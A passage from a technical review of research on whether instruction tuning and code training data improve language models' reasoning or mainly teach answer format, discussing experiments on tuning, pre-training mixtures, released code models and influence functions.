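Kung and Peng (2023) studied what models learn from instructions in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned a model with 770 million parameters on 756 language tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each instruction contained a definition of the task and some examples. In one version, they reduced each definition to the list of possible answers, so "Decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, and answer yes, no or maybe" would become "yes, no, maybe". They removed the definition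 entirely for tasks that call for free text. In another version, the examples had the right format but wrong answers.

Models tuned on stripped definitions did almost as well as those tuned on the originals. Misleading examples did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, though correct examples were slightly better from 200 items on. But the responses the models were trained to produce were always correct, and the models could have learned the tasks from those. The experiment therefore shows only that the models made little use of the instructions.

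Kung and Peng's comparison with random guessing is stronger evidence for format learning. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, they measured how often the model gave a valid label and how often it gave the right one. Splitting the score into a readable share and an accuracy among readable answers gives this:

| | Valid label | Right label | Right among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 27% | 12.8% | 47% |
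| Tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
| Random choice among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

*The last column is calculated from the other two.*

Tuning more than tripled the score, but the model became no better at choosing between labels. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%, well above guessing, so learning the format can't explain all of the gain. Llama, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 4.4% to 59.2% with full definitions and to 56.6% with stripped ones.

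Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found a similar pattern in a more recent model. They tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 false mathematical statements, each with a counterexample written as a line of Python. For the statement that every multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, the response could be `6`. The share of well-formed responses rose from 45% to 100%, but the share of correct responses rose only from 30% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance with 201 test questions.

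Among responses that Python could evaluate, accuracy fell from about 71% to 43%. This may be because the tuned model gave answers Python could evaluate to more of the hard questions. But the model had also learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed. With the training prompt, its score on 347 true statements fell from 27% to zero.

### Does tuning on Python make a general assistant?

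Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to code tuning in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They tuned two base models on each of five narrow tasks separately, then gave them a broad range of requests. One task was Python generation, with 374 short requests and matching programs from MBPP. A language model compared each response with one from the same base model tuned on the LIMA examples instead. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

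| Tuning data | Pairs | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on Python made both models better at answering requests unrelated to programming. They could still write a biography or a recipe rather than turning everything into code. Tuning on poems helped both models more, although the poetry set was also larger.

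Hewitt and colleagues got a similar effect without training. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities. The rules make ending the response more likely as it gets longer, change the probabilities of 15 words, and discourage repetition. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, more than it won after tuning on Python.

Base models may already connect instructions with suitable responses. Untuned Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. But the base model gives even higher probability to other continuations.

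These experiments measure how well a model behaves as an assistant, not whether it reasons correctly. Their main lesson for the code claim is that part of a code-tuned model's gain over its own base model may be an effect that tuning on poems would also have produced.

### Evidence that tuning teaches more than format

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They tuned Llama-3-8B on 100, 1,000 and all of the roughly 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, with solutions that split each problem into smaller questions. They used GPT-4o to check every wrong response for mistakes in format, reasoning and arithmetic. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Llama-3-70B showed the same trend, as did both models on questions that require combining two facts.

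This is good evidence that the later gains came from solving more problems. The correlations between error counts in math are weaker support than they look. Total mistakes tracked reasoning errors slightly more closely than format errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 and 0.93), but apparently across only four versions of the model. Most wrong answers to a word problem contain some error in reasoning, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would fall together almost regardless of the cause.

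The training and test questions were also of the same kind, so the experiment does not test transfer. The results could still reflect elicitation, because a model may need thousands of examples before it reliably uses an ability it already has.

Another of their experiments separates general question answering from reasoning more clearly. They wrote 100 two-step questions about news from after the model's training data ended, and put the relevant news item in the prompt. One question was, who is the father of the artist with 2023's most-streamed song on Spotify? The base model got 34% right, a version tuned on the LIMA examples 48%, and a version tuned on other one-step and two-step questions 71%. The LIMA version had already learned how to respond to a question, so that doesn't explain the last 23 points. The model may have learned to split a question into two, which the two-step training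 examples demonstrated.

**Changing only the last layer.** A language model's final step multiplies its internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a different group from the makers of TracePile, changed only this matrix in base Llama 2 models:

$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

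The researchers trained a new matrix, $\Delta W$, to imitate Llama 2's official chat version and left all earlier layers unchanged. They classified whatever $\Delta W$ could reproduce as superficial.

| Model | Base | Base with example responses in the prompt | Base with new last layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

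*Percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.*

The new layer recovered an average of 58% of the chat version's gain in math and the full gain on safety and toxicity. In one math problem, someone buys 3 dozen donuts, 2 dozen cupcakes and 6 dozen cheesecakes at different prices per dozen. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the chat version's correct answer, 694.

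This suggests that the "superficial" part includes working step by step as well as writing readable answers. Each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so a different opening phrase can change the whole response. The remaining 42% may reflect a deeper ability that the chat version learned, or a limit of the method.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit superficial changes to the last layer. They showed that other small changes led to higher scores. Their own measure is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use the model's parameters $\theta$:

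$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a compressed prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. For the base model Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. No untuned model in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Since 545 bytes is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, most of the ability must have come from pre-training.

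The results were different for the smaller SmolLM3. Its base version reached at most 58.4%, and only with about 6 gigabytes of changes, while the version with its developers' full post-training reached 82.8%. That gap is harder to explain by elicitation, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

A model with random parameters and no pre-training has no abilities for tuning to elicit. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tuned such models on long reasoning traces. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 51.0% of LiveCodeBench's programming problems, compared with 60.3% for a pre-trained model tuned in the same way. On MATH500, models with 7 billion parameters scored 79.5% without pre-training and 93.6% with it.

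Tuning can therefore teach a lot of content, at least for the kind of problem in the training data. But these models trained on about 100 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as LIMA. Zhang and colleagues used 10,196 pairs, which would be about 10 million tokens even if every response were 1,000 tokens long, so their experiment is much closer in size to LIMA.

### Reasoning traces with the wrong steps

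Waheed and colleagues did not test altered programs that looked normal but took the wrong steps. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) ran that kind of test on math in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using a base model with 1 billion parameters and the worked solutions from GSM8K.

Misra and colleagues used a script to add errors to worked solutions. In one problem, 6 students have both brown eyes and black hair. They are half of the brown-eyed students, who are two-thirds of the class. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12, then calculates the class size as 12 × 3/2 = 18. To imitate a forgotten step, the script deletes the division, so the last line becomes 12 × 3 = 36 and the final answer becomes 36. The layout stays the same. The researchers used six types of error, placed in the first or last calculation, in 10% to 100% of the solutions. In some versions, only the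 steps or only the final answer was wrong. Including the uncorrupted set, there were 361 versions of the data.

| Tuning data | After tuning | After tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight sums with random answers | | 69.3% |

*Share of GSM8K test questions with at least one correct answer in two attempts.*

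The results after tuning alone suggest that the model learned more than format. If it had learned only the layout, training on wrong steps should not have lowered its score, but the score fell by about 30 points, and almost to zero in the worst version. However, the harm from wrong steps doesn't show that correct steps teach a model to avoid mistakes. The model could have kept its ability to do arithmetic and imitated the errors, which would explain why reinforcement learning restored the scores so completely.

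The eight sums suggest instead that a model can gain from learning format alone. They were three-line examples such as 655 + 115 = 26, so they could teach only where to put the working and the answer. Yet training on them raised the score after reinforcement learning from 35.0% to 69.3%, a larger gain than thousands of correct solutions produced.

The scoring program accepted only answers in one exact layout, and the untuned model's traces were badly formatted. If the rewards depended on the same layout, the model would often have received no reward for correct work and so learned little from it.

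Misra and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches form and that the model learns to reason during reinforcement learning. Their evidence supports this when reinforcement learning follows tuning, in one small model on one set of problems. The conclusion fits less well for models that get no further training, because the correctness of the steps mattered a lot for them. Tuning on eight sums with correct answers also led to only 60.9%, so results from such small datasets may vary a good deal between runs.

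### Five tests for code tuning

Researchers could adapt these methods to find out what code instruction data does. Each test would compare a code-tuned model with a text-tuned control, and the first test would also include the base model.

| Test | Result that favors better reasoning | Result that favors format or elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the base model's prompt | The code-tuned model stays ahead | The base model catches up |
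| Questions in a format the base model already handles | The code-tuned model keeps its lead over text | The lead disappears |
| Many samples per question | The lead remains | The lead shrinks toward zero |
| Matched templates | The lead is similar with every template | The lead depends on the template |
| Tuning sets of 100 to 100,000 examples | The lead keeps growing | The lead is complete after about 100 |

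Tests that use familiar formats or matched templates mainly detect gains from more readable answers. Tests that use worked examples or repeated sampling are better at detecting whether tuning draws out abilities the model already had. A code-tuned model could therefore do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

The base model and both tuned models would get the same solved problems in their prompts, perhaps eight of them. The 545-byte result for Olmo 3 shows how far a base model can get with very little help, but it concerns math. It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison with code instruction data. The scores published by Twist and colleagues don't allow it, because they include none from before tuning.

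Kung and Peng showed how much a model's familiarity with the answer format can affect its score. When they forced two instruction-tuned models to choose a valid label, T0 rose from 34.0% to 51.3% and overtook TK-Instruct, which rose from 44.3% to 47.1%.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on code data by scoring fixed answer options. They found little gain from code, but their models couldn't write out any reasoning steps. A better test would let the model write its reasoning first and then restrict only the final answer to the valid options.

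In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, models first tuned on a few simple sums outscored the untuned model by up to 39 points with one attempt, but by less than 10 with 32 attempts. Most of the advantage therefore came from using an ability more reliably rather than from gaining it.

Checking whether a model gets at least one of several attempts right is useful only if random guessing is unlikely to succeed. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time. Wrongly formatted answers can also distort the results. Zouak and colleagues' tuned model led its base model by 5 points with one attempt and 15 points with eight, but more than half of the base model's responses were in the wrong format.

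Hassid and colleagues come closest to running this test on code data. They tuned pre-trained Qwen2.5 models on about 2.6 million programming problems with reasoning traces, then sampled several answers to each MATH500 question. No model scored above 0.1% with one attempt or 0.7% with five, so there was no lead to measure.

Those near-zero scores probably result at least partly from a template problem. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, and the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2% when only boxed answers counted, but 61.8% when other layouts counted too. Hassid and colleagues don't report scores under the looser rule for the code-tuned models.

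They interpret the result as a failure to generalize, and the models may really have lost some mathematical ability after so much training on programs. But Ren and colleagues' model answered nearly all of MATH500 correctly after tuning on programming problems with traces. Rescoring the existing responses with the relaxed rules would show how much of the collapse reflects lost ability.

*CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark for predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python functions, provides a more direct comparison. A model tuned on such predictions improved much more when the training and test items had the same format. It still beat the base model when the formats differed, so it had learned something besides the format. However, the test questions were also about code, so this improvement wasn't transfer to general reasoning.

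Raghavendra and colleagues tuned models on 100 to 10,000 programming examples, and performance kept rising with the amount of data. But they tested these models only on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. The main comparisons of code with text used 8,087, 10,196 and 120,000 pairs, with different models, data and tests, so combining them doesn't show how the gap between code and text changes with the amount of data.

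A proper test would use nested samples from the same two datasets and the same number of training steps at every size, since otherwise more data also means more training. It would also report the share of readable answers separately. If code's lead kept growing after that share levelled off, more readable answers couldn't explain the growth, though elicitation still could.

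## Evidence from pre-training, released models and data attribution

If instruction tuning mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, the pre-training data determines which abilities tuning can bring out. Experiments that vary the code in pre-training are therefore relevant to the claim about tuning, although they test a different intervention. They also use enough data for researchers to separate programs from the explanations around them, which is hard to do with 10,000 conversations.

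Differences between base models partly survive tuning. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pre-trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, then tuned them all on the same instructions. For each of 20 tests, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before and after tuning. It averaged 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. A correlation of 0.59 means the earlier scores account for about a third of the variation in the later ones. On two tests, the smaller models' ranking tended to reverse. None of the 20 tests involves math problems or long puzzles, so the correlation could be stronger or weaker for the kind of reasoning this report examines.

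### Pre-training with and without code

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) report the best-known positive result. They pre-trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Unlike Ma and colleagues, whose pre-training comparison also favored code, they kept the total number of tokens fixed. Their main measure is the average score on 11 tests of common sense, reading and basic science, such as choosing the most sensible ending for a story.

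| Pre-training data | After 400 billion tokens | After cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code, half text throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code at first, then 90% text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code at first, then 90% text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

*Average percentage of correct answers.*

The 8.2% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 49.0 to 53.0, or 4 percentage points. The second column shows results after cooldown, a final stage of 40 billion tokens with more high-quality data, including math and instructions. By then, the best code recipe led text by only 0.8 points, and the other two had fallen behind text.

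However, a fifth of the cooldown data was code, so the "text only" model saw some code at that stage. In a separate comparison, Aryabumi and colleagues ran the cooldown on the model in the third row with and without code. Its score rose by 3.6% in relative terms with code and did not rise without it. Since cooldown comes just before instruction tuning and uses similar data, this is some of the better evidence that code late in training can help. The result could also mean that a little code is enough, and that the 100 billion or more tokens of earlier code added hardly anything.

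None of the 11 tests requires many steps of reasoning. In the appendix, the smaller models' score on GSM8K rises from 2.9% without any code to 4.12% with code in every stage. That is about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319, or 1.7 standard errors, and the models still failed almost all of the problems.

The researchers also varied the kind of code in the training data. When they replaced 15% of a code-only dataset with GitHub issues, forum threads and notebooks, which mix code with prose, the model's score on the 11 tests rose by 6.3% and its programming score fell by 9.4%. This fits the idea that the text around the code helps, but code-only data contains very little English, so almost any prose might have had the same effect. Replacing 10% of the code with verified, machine-written Python problems raised the score on the 11 tests by 9% and the programming score by 44.9%.

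When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing text, so either change could explain a difference in performance. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore used two designs. In one, code replaced text. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code, with text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens as a control. They trained five models for each mixture from different random starts, which few of the tuning studies did.

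With 374 million parameters, their models got better at arithmetic as the share of code rose, although in the first design the scores peaked at 40% to 50% code. The models also got better at translating sentences into logical notation. A sentence like "The child on the stairs drew a boat" would become something like this:

```
draw(agent = child(on = stairs), theme = boat)
```

The hard items use familiar phrases in new grammatical positions. For example, "on the stairs" might modify only objects in the training data but a subject in the test item. In the fixed-total design, the trend line for hard items written in the simpler of two notations rises by 14.7 points between no code and all code.

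The improvement could come from format learning, since code is full of brackets. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models trained on more code balanced their parentheses more often, and in that design they did not. The models seem to have improved at working out who did what to whom. This is one of the few results in this area where researchers tested the format explanation directly and it failed, though they checked only parentheses.

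But models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, and at answering questions about general knowledge and what a speaker implies. On BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, code made the results more variable and raised the best quarter of the trends. Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to improve performance overall, but the change in the average is not statistically significant in the multiple-choice results they show in detail ($p = 0.10$).

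They also suspected that code might help partly because it comes with descriptions of what it does. Their code data included comments, so they could not test this.

### Separating programs from explanations

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to make that separation. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language, math, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

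"Code" here means standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations removed. The mixed domain contains notebooks, question-and-answer pages and similar documents that alternate between code snippets and prose, often about problems in math, science or finance. A file with only the function for counting weeks of saving would go into the code domain, while a web page with the savings problem, a worked solution and the function would go into the mixed domain.

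They then pre-trained one model on all the data and another without the pure code, increasing every other domain in proportion to keep the number of tokens equal. Both models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

As expected, the model with code was much better at programming, but its average score on math tests was 14.38% lower than that of the model without code. It scored 0.4% higher on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but on harder problems it scored 22.64% lower (MATH), 47.16% lower (the competition problems of OlympiadBench) and 71.53% lower (Minerva-Math). It also did about 2% worse on two tests of common sense.

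These percentages are relative, so they look dramatic where scores are low. A fall from 14% to 10% is a drop of 29% but only 4 points. The appendix has actual scores for four smaller models, which give a milder picture:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | All listed math tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 9.9 / 13.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
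| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Standard, 5B | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Standard, 1B | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

*Percentage of correct answers with code / without code. The last column is calculated from the individual results, because the paper's own averages don't match them.*

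The models without code always had the higher average and did better on MATH500, but the gap in the averages was only 3% to 6% in relative terms. On OlympiadBench, where the main model with code did so badly, all four smaller models did better with code. On Minerva-Math, two did better with code and two did better without it. The pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe as robust across model sizes therefore holds for the average but not for the hardest tests.

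The size of the corpus is also a poor guide to how much text each model was trained on. For a model with 16 experts, the appendix lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. If each sequence has 4,096 tokens, the model was trained on about 200 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the corpus.

The experiment behind this drop compares code with the data that replaces it, some of which is math. If code makes up 20% of the data and math 10%, removing the code raises the share of math to $10/0.8 = 12.5\%$, so the model sees a quarter more math. That very likely helps on math tests. The result is useful to a developer who must choose between code and math within a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that training on code makes a model worse at math. Zhao and colleagues also describe the result as a trade-off within a budget.

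Even so, the result is a problem for the idea that programs teach general procedures. If they did, pure code should have made up for at least some of the lost math and text, but the net effect was negative. A failure to learn how programs work doesn't explain this, because the four smaller models scored 8 to 14 points higher with code on CRUXEval, which tests execution prediction.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to mixed data. They point out that Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code, and that such files contain a lot of ordinary knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues included the mixed domain in the training data for both of their models, so they could only infer its contribution by elimination. A direct test would remove the mixed documents and keep the programs.

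They ran another experiment on structured explanations, using only math data. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to find math documents that looked like code. It picked mathematical documents with numbered steps, indentation and checks at the end. When these replaced part of the other math data, the average math score rose by 17.56% in relative terms, and programming scores fell by only about 1%. Scores on OlympiadBench rose by 47.78%, while those on GSM8K fell by 6.29%.

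So text laid out like a program, but that isn't one, can help with hard problems. The classifier may have selected for clearer reasoning, or just for longer and more complete solutions. The selected documents averaged 2,821 units of length, compared with 531 in the original MATH set. Either way, the experiment supports the value of written-out steps in math but leaves the claim about mixtures of code and text untested.

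### Is code instruction data pure or mixed?

Much code instruction data, including the ShareGPT conversations that Zhang and colleagues used, counts as mixed under Zhao and colleagues' definitions. If mixed data is what improves reasoning, the gains that Zhang and colleagues found are compatible with the losses that Zhao and colleagues found.

Other tuning data, such as the bare programs of Waheed and colleagues, is much closer to pure code. The instructions are still in English, but the model learns to write only the response, whereas in pre-training it learns to write the whole document, including the prose before the code.

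If the mixture is what matters, tuning on programs alone should help less than tuning on programs with explanations. Twist et al. and Waheed et al. found little evidence of this in their experiments.

Code may affect pre-training and instruction tuning differently. The model has to learn math during pre-training, so every token of code takes the place of text that could teach it. Ten thousand tuning examples can't displace that knowledge, but they can change how the model answers. Tuning on code may still weaken math to a lesser degree, which could explain the lower arithmetic scores that Zhang and colleagues found after tuning on code alone.

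### Comparing released models

A cheaper approach is to compare models that companies have already released, one general and one specialized in code. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, did this with TF-Bench, a set of 188 tasks in the programming language Haskell. The model sees a function and the types of its parts, and has to work out the type of the whole. An easy item in this style would be:

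```haskell
not :: Bool -> Bool
map :: (a -> b) -> [a] -> [b]
flipAll = map not
```

`not` turns one truth value into another, and `map` applies a function to every item in a list. `flipAll` must therefore turn a list of truth values into another such list, which Haskell writes as `[Bool] -> [Bool]`. In the "pure" version of the benchmark, the names are gone:

```haskell
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: (t1 -> t2) -> [t1] -> [t2]
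f3 = f2 f1
```

The deduction is the same, and the answer is now `[T1] -> [T1]`. A model that relied on recognizing `map` and `not` would do worse here.

| General model → specialized model | Standard version | Pure version |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | | |
| Gemma 7B → CodeGemma | 48.9 → 53.2 | 7.5 → 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B → Coder | 29.8 → 55.3 | 8.0 → 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 236B → Coder | 38.3 → 80.9 | 11.2 → 36.7 |
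| Mistral 22B → Codestral | 61.2 → 63.3 | 19.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Coder | 30.3 → 36.7 | 6.9 → 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Coder | 66.0 → 61.2 | 21.3 → 21.3 |
| Largest Qwen2.5 → Coder | 74.5 → 82.5 | 36.2 → 31.9 |
| **Math** | | |
| Mistral 7B → Mathstral | 45.2 → 47.3 | 8.0 → 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B → Math | 40.4 → 43.1 | 3.2 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2-72B → Math | 63.8 → 71.3 | 21.8 → 33.5 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

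Six of the seven code models beat their general counterparts on the standard version. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 4.79 points. On the pure version, two code models did worse and one stayed the same. All three math models improved on both versions, with larger gains on the pure one. He et al. conclude that tuning on code encourages models to rely on names, while tuning on math may strengthen abstract deduction.

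The math models' steady improvement on a test about programs is striking. But Qwen2.5-7B's loss is only nine of 188 tasks, about one standard error of the difference between independent samples. Codestral's loss of 16 tasks on the pure version is harder to dismiss. The biggest gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. The general DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters scored far below a Qwen model with 7 billion, so something other than reasoning, such as the form of its answers, probably lowered its score.

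The comparison also doesn't control for several things. Petty and colleagues note that code versions of open models are usually made by further pre-training the general version, so they have been trained on more data in total. Companies often don't disclose what was in that data, and a "code" model may have trained on plenty of math and text as well. The two versions can also differ in their instruction tuning. The table doesn't include both a code and a math version of any general model, so the difference between the two groups could come from the choice of models.

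The choice of test matters even more for the claim about general reasoning. Deducing types in Haskell is a programming task, so a code model's improvement on it is not evidence of transfer to other kinds of reasoning. Failures on this task are more informative, because training on code that improved a model's general reasoning should at least have improved its reasoning about programs.

### Tracing scores back to training examples

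All the experiments so far compare whole datasets. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single training example from the finished model. Measuring that effect exactly would require removing the example and training the model again. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 17,000 would take 17,000 training runs.

Let $z$ be a training example, $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ the model's loss on it, and $f(\theta)$ the quantity of interest. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is

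$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term, together with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on $z$ moves the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives the resulting change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The first term measures whether this change raises $f$.

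Suppose a model has just one parameter, with $\nabla f = 3$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla \mathcal{L} = -4$. The influence is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) = 6$, so raising this example's training weight by 0.01 should raise $f$ by about 0.06. If $f$ is the average log-probability of correct answers, those answers become about 6% more likely on average.

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied this to instruction tuning. They first tuned Llama-3-8B on 100,000 math problems with short solutions and 75,000 programming exercises. For $f$, they used the average log-probability of about 100 correct answers, from GSM8K for math and MBPP for programming.

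The examples that helped most with math were math problems, but many programming exercises also had fairly high scores. The math problems that helped most with programming were symbolic, such as solving for an unknown $x$. Formal competition problems helped more than everyday word problems, and hard problems helped more than easy ones.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model on 17,000 problems with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Hard math and hard programming problems had the most influence on math performance. Easy programming problems had more influence on programming performance than hard ones did. The researchers suggest that easy problems show the structure of a program more clearly, and that the math traces already supply the logic.

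### Changing the data to match

To test these estimates, Kou and colleagues built a dataset the same size as the original, replacing easy math problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones. They also built the opposite version and trained models on all three datasets.

| Model | Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
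| 7B | Harder math, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B | Easier math, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B | Original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B | Harder math, easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B | Easier math, harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

The recommended version matched or beat the original in every comparison. It doubled the smaller model's AIME 2024 score, but only from three problems to six. The gains were five questions out of 500 on MATH500 and about six out of 400 on LiveCodeBench. With the smaller model, the opposite version also beat the original on both AIME exams, although the influence scores predicted that it would do worse. Each exam has only 30 problems, so these differences could easily be luck.

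More importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether code helps with math. According to the influence scores, hard programming problems are the ones that help, and the recommended version removed them. If its math scores really improved, the harder math problems are probably why. A proper test would remove the programming examples with the highest influence on math in one run, remove the same number at random in another, and compare the two models.

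Many of the traces contain a search for a second method after the right answer has been reached, which some researchers regard as wasted effort. When Kou and colleagues cut these passages and retrained the smaller model, its score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. The cuts also shortened the training data, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit comes from the trace.

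The formula can also assign influence to single tokens. In math traces, the most influential tokens were often words like "wait", "however" and "therefore". In programming traces, they were mostly headings, code markers and syntax. Opening phrases such as "Okay, so I" also scored highly. These phrases contain no reasoning, so their influence probably comes from starting the model on a long trace, which is closer to elicitation than to learning a procedure.

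### What influence scores leave out

The scores depend on several approximations. The formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, while a new dataset changes thousands of examples at once, and their effects may not add up. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute. Kou and colleagues therefore approximated it, used only part of each layer and left out the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. They also cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removes the end of many reasoning traces.

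A more basic problem for the dispute about format is that an example can raise the probability of a correct answer by teaching the model to phrase things as that answer does. Kou and colleagues also used questions that the model had already answered correctly, so their scores show which examples make it more confident in solutions it can already produce, but not which examples would let it solve something new.

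Finally, they looked only at examples with a positive influence, but harmful examples matter too. An earlier study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered questions about simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. Code was heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. The average effect of many code examples could therefore be close to zero even if individual programs have large effects, which might help explain why studies with different code data disagree.

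The same study has some of the best evidence that models learn procedures from code. To find the slope between the points (2, 3) and (5, 9), a model has to calculate $(9 - 3)/(5 - 2) = 2$. The influential documents rarely contained the answers to such questions. For slopes, they often contained the method, sometimes as a program like this:

```python
def slope(x1, y1, x2, y2):
    return (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)
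```

A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too. There was no such overlap for factual questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

Ruis and colleagues also checked their method by retraining. Removing the most influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Kou and colleagues could have run this check on their programming examples.

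Ruis and colleagues found transfer between problems of the same type; for example, a program that calculates slopes helped with questions about slopes. They leave open whether code can teach something that applies across types. To improve general reasoning, code tuning would have to produce that broader transfer, such as from a program that counts weeks of saving to a puzzle about who is whose grandmother.
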